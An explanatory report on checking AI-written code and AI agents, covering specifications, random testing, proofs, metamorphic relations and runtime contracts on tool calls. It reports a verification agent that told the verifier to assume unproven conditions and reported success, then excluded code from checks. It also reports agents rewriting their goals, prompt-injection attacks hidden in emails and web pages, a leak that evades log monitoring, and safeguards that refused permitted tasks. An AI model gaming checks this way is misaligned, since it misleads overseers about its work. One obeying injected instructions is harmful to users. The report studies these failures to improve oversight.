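Vempaty and colleagues warn against reading the 1.9% as the share of meaningful contracts. Their check looks for a postcondition that mentions something defined in a separate specification file, so it rejects a good postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result is twice the input", and accepts an empty one that has been given a name in that file. The 5.3% is harder to dismiss, since a program with no postcondition contains no general claim about its output. But it comes from one prompt and one model, and Vempaty and colleagues place the blame on the habit of reporting only the verifier's acceptance rate, not on the pipeline.

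The paper's own pipeline, VCG, rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, some of the programs it fully verified failed hidden tests, including 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) on a set of Rust exercises and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on problems from VeriContest. The most likely cause is a weak specification. For instance, a specification for finding the largest number in a list might require only that the result not be negative, and a program that returns 0 for `[5, 3, 7]` would satisfy it. Errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some of the failures.

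Passing the tests did not mean the specification was good, either. Vempaty and colleagues ran the benchmark's specification checks on the 1,316 VeriContest programs that VCG had verified and that had passed the tests. Only 535 (41%) passed, although the checks are strict and require the precondition to match the reference exactly.

Poor test coverage also lets errors through. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues from Python projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, then had Claude Opus 4.8 fix the issues. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still broke the specification on some input.

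### Using cheap checks to protect expensive ones

Each method can make up for another's weakness. The simplest combination is to test a specification before proving anything against it, as LeetProof does, because a proof against a faulty specification is wasted work. LeetProof also runs each program on random inputs before it attempts the proof.

Random tests can also check a proof's assumptions. A fix to a large Python project calls many existing functions, and verifying all of them would take too long. Ma and colleagues replace each one with an axiom, a statement about the function that the proof assumes is true. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The proof of the fix assumes that an existing function, called with a certain setting, returns all the points of the plot in order.

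If the axiom were false, the proof would still succeed but would be worthless. The researchers therefore run the real function on random and hand-picked inputs, and a single violation rejects the axiom. The proof is also about a translation of the Python code, which could be wrong, so they compare an executable version of the verified code with the real patched function on at least 100,000 generated inputs.

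Amazon's S3, a cloud storage service, is the best-documented case of a company choosing a different check for each risk. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues describe their work on ShardStore, the program that keeps customers' data on S3's disks, in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (2021). ShardStore had more than 40,000 lines of Rust and changed constantly, so the team considered a full proof impractical.

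They wrote reference models instead. A reference model is a simple program that behaves as the real one should, without the complications that make the real one fast and durable. ShardStore's index, which records where each piece of data is, uses an elaborate structure spread across the disk, but its reference model is an ordinary table in memory. A property-based test generates a random sequence of operations, applies each one to both versions and compares the results. The reference models total 450 lines, about 1% of the size of the implementation.

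The team matched the checks to the risks as follows:

- **Wrong results in ordinary use.** They ran tens of millions of random sequences before each release.
- **Data loss in a crash.** They added random crashes to the sequences and specified which recent data a crash may lose. An exhaustive version that tried every possible state of the disk was far slower and found no more bugs.
- **Clashes between simultaneous tasks.** For small, critical pieces of code, one tool tried every order in which the steps could interleave. The largest tests had over a million steps, so another tool sampled orders at random.
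- **Corrupted data on disk.** They proved that the code that reads the data can't crash on any sequence of bytes up to a size limit, and tested it on random inputs above the limit.

These checks stopped 16 bugs from reaching customers. One bug lost data only when a record ran slightly onto a second disk page, a crash wiped that page, and part of the record's random identifier happened to match the marker that starts every record. Probably no one would have thought to write an example test for that case. Another failure first appeared in a sequence of 61 operations with nine crashes, which the tool reduced to six operations with one crash.

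Two specialists spent nine months on the models and tests, and a third specialist spent three months. The models and tests were about 20% of the size of the implementation, while proofs of comparable storage systems had taken three to ten times as much code as the systems. Engineers with no background in formal methods later took over most of the maintenance.

The tests missed at least one bug they should have caught, which a human reviewer found. Every test used such a large cache that the program rarely had to fetch anything from outside it, and the bug was in the fetching code. A proof would have covered that code for any cache size.

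### Does cheap AI proof make the middle levels obsolete?

Bornholt and colleagues chose not to prove the code correct because proofs took too much work and the code kept changing. Both reasons are much weaker now. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) argues that the labor of writing proofs, more than any limit of the theory, has kept verified software out of everyday engineering. If so, an overseer who can get proofs with little effort might skip the random tests.

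The effort needed to write a formal proof has fallen most strikingly in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents have since reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long. The agents had some help from the first proof, including 47 of its lemmas.

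Readers can trust the theorem without reading the 13 million lines of proof, because Lean checks the proof and the statement fits on one line: if n is a whole number above 2, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers. Mathematicians agreed on that statement long ago, and Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a formal version. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic used a program to confirm that Claude had proved exactly Mathlib's statement using only Lean's three standard axioms. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been formalizing a more modern proof, explains in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that Claude followed an argument from 1995. The choice of argument doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

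Software rarely comes with a statement like that. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers or the researchers' time. The agents wrote about 1.3 million lines of definitions and proofs for a kernel of 6,657 lines, and the work exposed 11 bugs in xv6.

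One of their theorems describes what may appear on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of several listed errors. Stating the theorem precisely for all the commands it covers takes 4,627 lines of definitions, in addition to an existing processor model of about 21,000 lines. A person can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, but checking that thousands of lines describe the right behavior is a serious job, and neither Lean nor Rocq can do it.

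Simple tests were useful even here. The theorem restricts what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich rule this out by starting the system, typing the command and checking that the output appears. They also ran 77 tests to compare their model of the hardware with an emulator and two other implementations, and found 35 discrepancies. In one, their model always handled disk requests in order, while the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They had to correct the model and then update the proof of the disk driver.

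The proof also found bugs that testing was unlikely to find. The developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator that starts with a certain memory feature switched on. The feature starts switched off under the official specification, and xv6 never turned it on, but every test on that emulator would still have passed.

Changing code is less of an obstacle than it was for the S3 team. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proofs 26 times for new versions of xv6. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, though the slowest took 12.2 hours.

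Verified security software also takes less human effort to produce than it used to. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents wrote and verified encryption and networking code in SPARK, a language designed for verification. Philipp estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less human effort than doing it by hand. The estimate is rough because it rests on one comparison, between about six hours of supervision and about six weeks of work by a junior developer.

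For most of this software, the proofs established only that the code was free of run-time errors such as overflow. The program for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, put two fields in the wrong order when it derived its encryption keys. None of the 49,280 proof steps failed, because nobody had written a property about the order of the fields. A test on a single connection to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, exposed the error when the opening exchange succeeded but the first encrypted message failed.

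When it couldn't prove some of the conditions in one module, Philipp's agent also told the verifier to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from verification. An overseer who accepts an AI-written proof therefore needs a list of everything the proof assumes and all the code it leaves out. Lean and Rocq can print the axioms behind a theorem, which makes the assumptions easy to list.

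Proofs are still not available for all code. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write code and proofs for 43 multi-module projects, given the specifications. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent. Newer agents will probably do better. *RAIN* (2026), a system for writing Rocq proofs, completed more than 90% of the proofs in a recent project, at a lower cost than general coding agents.

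Lahiri takes the opposite view of the bottleneck from *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. He argues that verification tools go unused for lack of specifications to check. The experiment by Ma and colleagues supports him. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the issues unaided and 95.1% when the researchers gave it a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification and prove its code against it, it did no better than unaided. The most common fault was a specification that covered only part of the required behavior.

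Even when proofs are easy to produce, they should therefore replace random testing only in some places. If the task has an agreed specification and the code depends on little else, as with a sorting function or a parser for a published format, an overseer should ask for a proof. A random test of the same property would then add little. Most software has neither an agreed specification nor a simple environment, so the overseer still needs properties that people can read and run. Much of the random testing will move from the code to the specification, the axioms and the model of the hardware, which a proof assumes are correct.

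Testing the code first often makes sense even when a proof is practical. A failed proof attempt doesn't show whether the program, the specification or the prover is at fault. A failed random test often takes a fraction of a second and gives a counterexample.

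## What do these checks fail to see?

A property can refer only to what a test can observe, usually a program's input and output. Some errors don't show up there, and neither more random inputs nor a proof of the same property will expose them.

### Decisions that the output doesn't show

The job scheduler cronie, one of the programs that Naziri and colleagues tested, reads a file in which some lines are settings and others are jobs. The manual specifies which is which, so the property is easy to state. But cronie's output doesn't show whether it treated a line as a setting or a job, so a test has nothing to compare with the manual.

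The agent tested indirectly whether cronie reads a line as a setting or a job. Cronie allows at most 1,000 settings, so the test writes 1,000 settings to a file and then adds the line. Cronie reports an error if it reads the line as a setting and accepts the file if it reads the line as a job. The agent could write this test only because it had information about a limit unrelated to the property being tested.

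Naziri and colleagues suggest adding probes that expose a program's internal decisions, though they did not try this. An overseer of new AI-written code can ask for such probes from the start. For a scheduler, the overseer could require a function that takes a line and returns "setting" or "job", and test that function directly. The scheduler must act on the function's result. If it only logs the label and makes the decision elsewhere, it could still behave wrongly when the label is right.

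### When nobody knows the right answer

Often nobody can tell whether the output of a simulation or an optimization program is correct. A tester can still compare runs using a metamorphic relation, such as one that swaps the start and end of a route. Chen and colleagues proposed this method in 1998.

Suppose a program computes sines and the tester has no table of correct values. In radians, sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x. If the program uses the approximation x − x³/6, which is accurate only for small angles, it returns 0.833 for x = 1 and 0.505 for x = π − 1. The two results should be equal, so at least one is wrong.

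A wrong function can also satisfy the relation. If a program returns twice the sine, both sides double and remain equal. *PSALM* (2025) lists two more relations for the sine, written here in degrees:

- sin(−x) = −sin(x)
- sin(x + y) = sin(x) × sin(90° − y) + sin(y) × sin(90° − x)

The second of these catches the doubled sine. With x = 30° and y = 60°, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. But other wrong functions still pass:

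| What the program computes | sin(180° − x) = sin(x) | sin(−x) = −sin(x) | Formula for x + y | Returns 1 for 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sin(x) | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Always 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| sin(5x) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last function passes every check in the table because 5 × 90° is 450°, which is 90° plus a full turn. An example test at 10° exposes the error, because the function returns 0.766 instead of 0.174. Testers who use metamorphic relations should therefore also test against any known correct values, even if there are only a few.

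A relation is also more useful if a likely mistake would break it. For a program that finds shortest routes, Chen and colleagues suggest picking a place along the returned route and asking for the shortest distances from the start to that place and from there to the end. The two distances should add up to the original one. Unlike swapping the start and the end, this check works with one-way roads.

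*A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) mentions conservation laws as one kind of relation for testing scientific programs. For example, a simulation of the planets should keep total energy constant. A simulation with the wrong mass for Jupiter would also keep it constant, so this check would miss the error.

Relations can also test the software that runs language models. Naziri and colleagues' agent checked that a model's response does not depend on which other requests the software is handling. This check can expose a fault in the software, but a bad answer will pass if it is the same in both runs.

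*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) examines which errors such relations can catch when a model turns a written problem into mathematics for a solver. Each number in the problem has a role, such as a budget or a cost, and changing it should move the best result in a known direction. In one example, raising a budget from 200 to 401 worsened the best result from 3,540 to 3,890. A larger budget cannot do this if the mathematics is right, because the old plan is still affordable.

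Their tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct formulations. The researchers then planted errors and ran the tests twice, with and without a correct formulation to consult:

| Planted error | Caught with a correct formulation | Caught without one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing instead of minimizing, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| A constraint in the wrong direction | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
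| A missing constraint | 42.9% | 0% |
| The whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the objective is harmless because the same plan is still the best, but a missing constraint can be disastrous. The last column is the relevant one for an overseer, who rarely has a correct formulation. Without one, the tests take their list of constraints from the model's own formulation, so they don't check for any constraint the model left out.

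A language model that judged the formulations caught 105 of 108 faulty ones. The tests caught 63, and the judge missed only one of those. But the judge rejected about 12% of correct formulations. The main advantage of the tests is that a failure proves something is wrong, provided the roles of the numbers are right. When a small model read the roles from the text, the tests flagged 155 of 562 formulations that had given the right answer, and about three quarters of those flags came from misread roles.

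### Qualities without a formula

No one has a formula for whether a summary is fair or a software design is wise. A program can check parts of the work, such as a summary's format, whether its totals add up and whether every quotation appears in the source. These checks are worth running, since a simple text search will find an invented quotation. But a summary that quotes only "the drug works" from the sentence "the drug works in adults but not in children" will pass that search.

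Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how misleading such a pass can be. They had 14 models write research reports with links to sources, then checked whether each link worked. A language model calibrated against human review judged whether the linked page supported the claim. Among the 11 leading commercial models, 94% to 100% of the links worked, but the linked pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

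The gap between working links and supported claims grew when the models searched more. As the researchers raised GPT-5.4's limit from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, while over 92% of its links still worked. An overseer who checked only whether the links worked would have seen almost no change. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on how strictly the judge reads the source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another measure that put citation accuracy between 78% and 94%.

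Counting the opinions in a summary can measure part of its fairness, but not how much space each side gets. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) compares the shares of positive and negative opinions that a summary of reviews mentions. If the summary covers 80% of the negative opinions and 50% of the positive ones, it leans negative. A summary that mentions every opinion could get a perfect score even if it gives the complaints one short clause and the praise three paragraphs.

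This kind of slant is common. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) studied how news summaries shape a story through emphasis and omission. Across 27 models, they found that AI-written summaries often did this more than human-written ones. They used model judgments calibrated against experts because no simple count could measure it.

For qualities like these, the overseer should use automatic checks only to reject work. Someone still has to read a summary that passes, and the checks can help by showing each quotation next to the paragraph it came from. A tool can confirm that a design meets its speed target, but an experienced engineer has to judge whether it will be easy to change in two years.

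### Time, side effects and secrets

A function can sort a list correctly and also send a copy of it to a third party. No check of only the function's input and output would detect this.

Code that passes these checks can also waste time. Suppose someone fixes the faulty quicksort so that it keeps repeated elements. Given 1,000 different numbers already in order, it still picks the smallest remaining number as the pivot every time, so it calls itself once per element and exceeds Python's default limit on nested calls. With a higher limit it returns the right answer but makes about a million comparisons, while a merge sort needs fewer than 10,000. The overseer can test for this by having the program count its comparisons and setting a maximum. Counting is more reliable than timing, which varies with the machine. The generator also has to include long ordered lists, which random draws almost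 never produce.

Tasks that run at the same time can cause errors that none of them would cause alone. Suppose an account holds $100 and two requests to withdraw $80 arrive together. If both read the balance before either updates it, both succeed. Each request would work correctly on its own, so the property has to cover the whole sequence of events, and the test has to vary the order of those events, as the Amazon S3 team did.

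*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes recording an AI agent's actions as a log of events and stating properties of the log, for example that a resource must be released before it is acquired again. If an agent acquires a file and passes it to a sub-agent, the log might record the first agent's release before or after the sub-agent's work. The same run could therefore pass or fail depending on the order recorded.

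Checking some security properties requires comparing two runs of a program. To test whether a program's output reveals a password, the overseer can run the program twice, changing only the password, and require identical output. This requirement is a metamorphic relation, and "output" has to include everything an attacker could observe, such as how long the program took.

Barke and Murali also give an example of a leak that would not appear in a log. An agent is allowed to read an email and reply to the sender, unless the sender used a no-reply address. The agent reads the email, leaks a password and then sends a proper reply. If the log records only reading and sending email, the logged actions follow the rule. Barke and Murali suggest listing the actions the agent may take and blocking everything else.

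### Contracts on an agent's actions

When an agent acts through tools, such as a payment system or an email account, the overseer can check each tool call against a contract before it takes effect. Barke and Murali list many rules that such contracts can state, and *Agent Contracts* (2026) adds budgets:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Permission | A sub-agent has no permission that its parent agent lacks |
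| Budget | The agent uses at most 100,000 tokens and 50 calls |
| Order | The agent authenticates a customer before looking up the order |
| Information flow | Nothing that comes from a confidential source leaves the company |
| Time | The agent returns a result within a set number of seconds |

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that enforces rules of this kind. Suppose a contract allows refunds only after approval and only up to $42. When the agent proposes a tool call, ContrAgent checks simple facts about it, such as the tool's name, the amount and whether an approval came earlier. If the agent proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call and returns the reason, so that the agent can try something else. The check doesn't use a language model, and it always gives the same result on the same facts.

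They tested it on customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written procedures permitted some tasks and forbade others:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| The procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model that judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

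The prompt and the second model blocked forbidden tasks, but mostly by refusing permitted ones as well. With a weaker version of Gemini, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Newer models probably follow written procedures better, which would shrink ContrAgent's advantage. The benchmark also suits contracts, because its procedures are explicit lists of conditions. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

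Contracts are worse at enforcing things an agent must eventually do. If an agent has to confirm every refund by email, ContrAgent cannot report a violation while the session is running, because the agent might still send the email. It can remind the agent at the end and record a failure if the agent still doesn't send it. A stricter contract could require the email to be the agent's next action, and ContrAgent would then block anything else.

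Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on 22 models. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The contracts cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. That result is probably optimistic, because the contracts used the benchmark's own information about which recipients were legitimate for each task. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted to distract the agent. In the rest, the agent made a harmful call with values that were legitimate in themselves.

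A contract on tool calls also can't detect whether an action did what the user wanted. Suppose a customer has two orders and asks the agent to cancel the one that will arrive late. The agent authenticates the customer, picks the wrong order, checks that it can be canceled and cancels it. The agent has broken no rule about permissions, budgets or the order of steps.

*AgentSpec* (2025) describes another rule system, in which each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tried it with three rules, against deleting files, sending data out through web requests and opening system files. Some agents in that study failed by rewriting their goal or doing extra work, which an agent can do without breaking any of the three rules.

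Writing the aim into the contract does not solve this. *Agent Contracts* gives the example of a code review agent that must correctly identify 80% of the issues in the code. The requirement is clear, but a monitor can't check it during a real review because it would need a complete list of the issues.

An agent can also achieve the user's aim while breaking the contract. When Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service conversations, 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. An overseer who treated every violation as a failure would have rejected nearly all of these runs, so the contract should distinguish rules that prevent harm from rules about style.

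For actions that are hard to undo, the best remedy is to ask the user. A contract can require the agent to get confirmation before it cancels an order, and the request should state the consequence in plain words, such as "This cancels the order arriving on Tuesday and keeps the one arriving on Friday." The user can then spot a mistake without knowing the agent's tools or rules. If the agent asked before every minor action, users would learn to approve requests without reading them, so the contract should require confirmation only for the few actions where a mistake would be serious.
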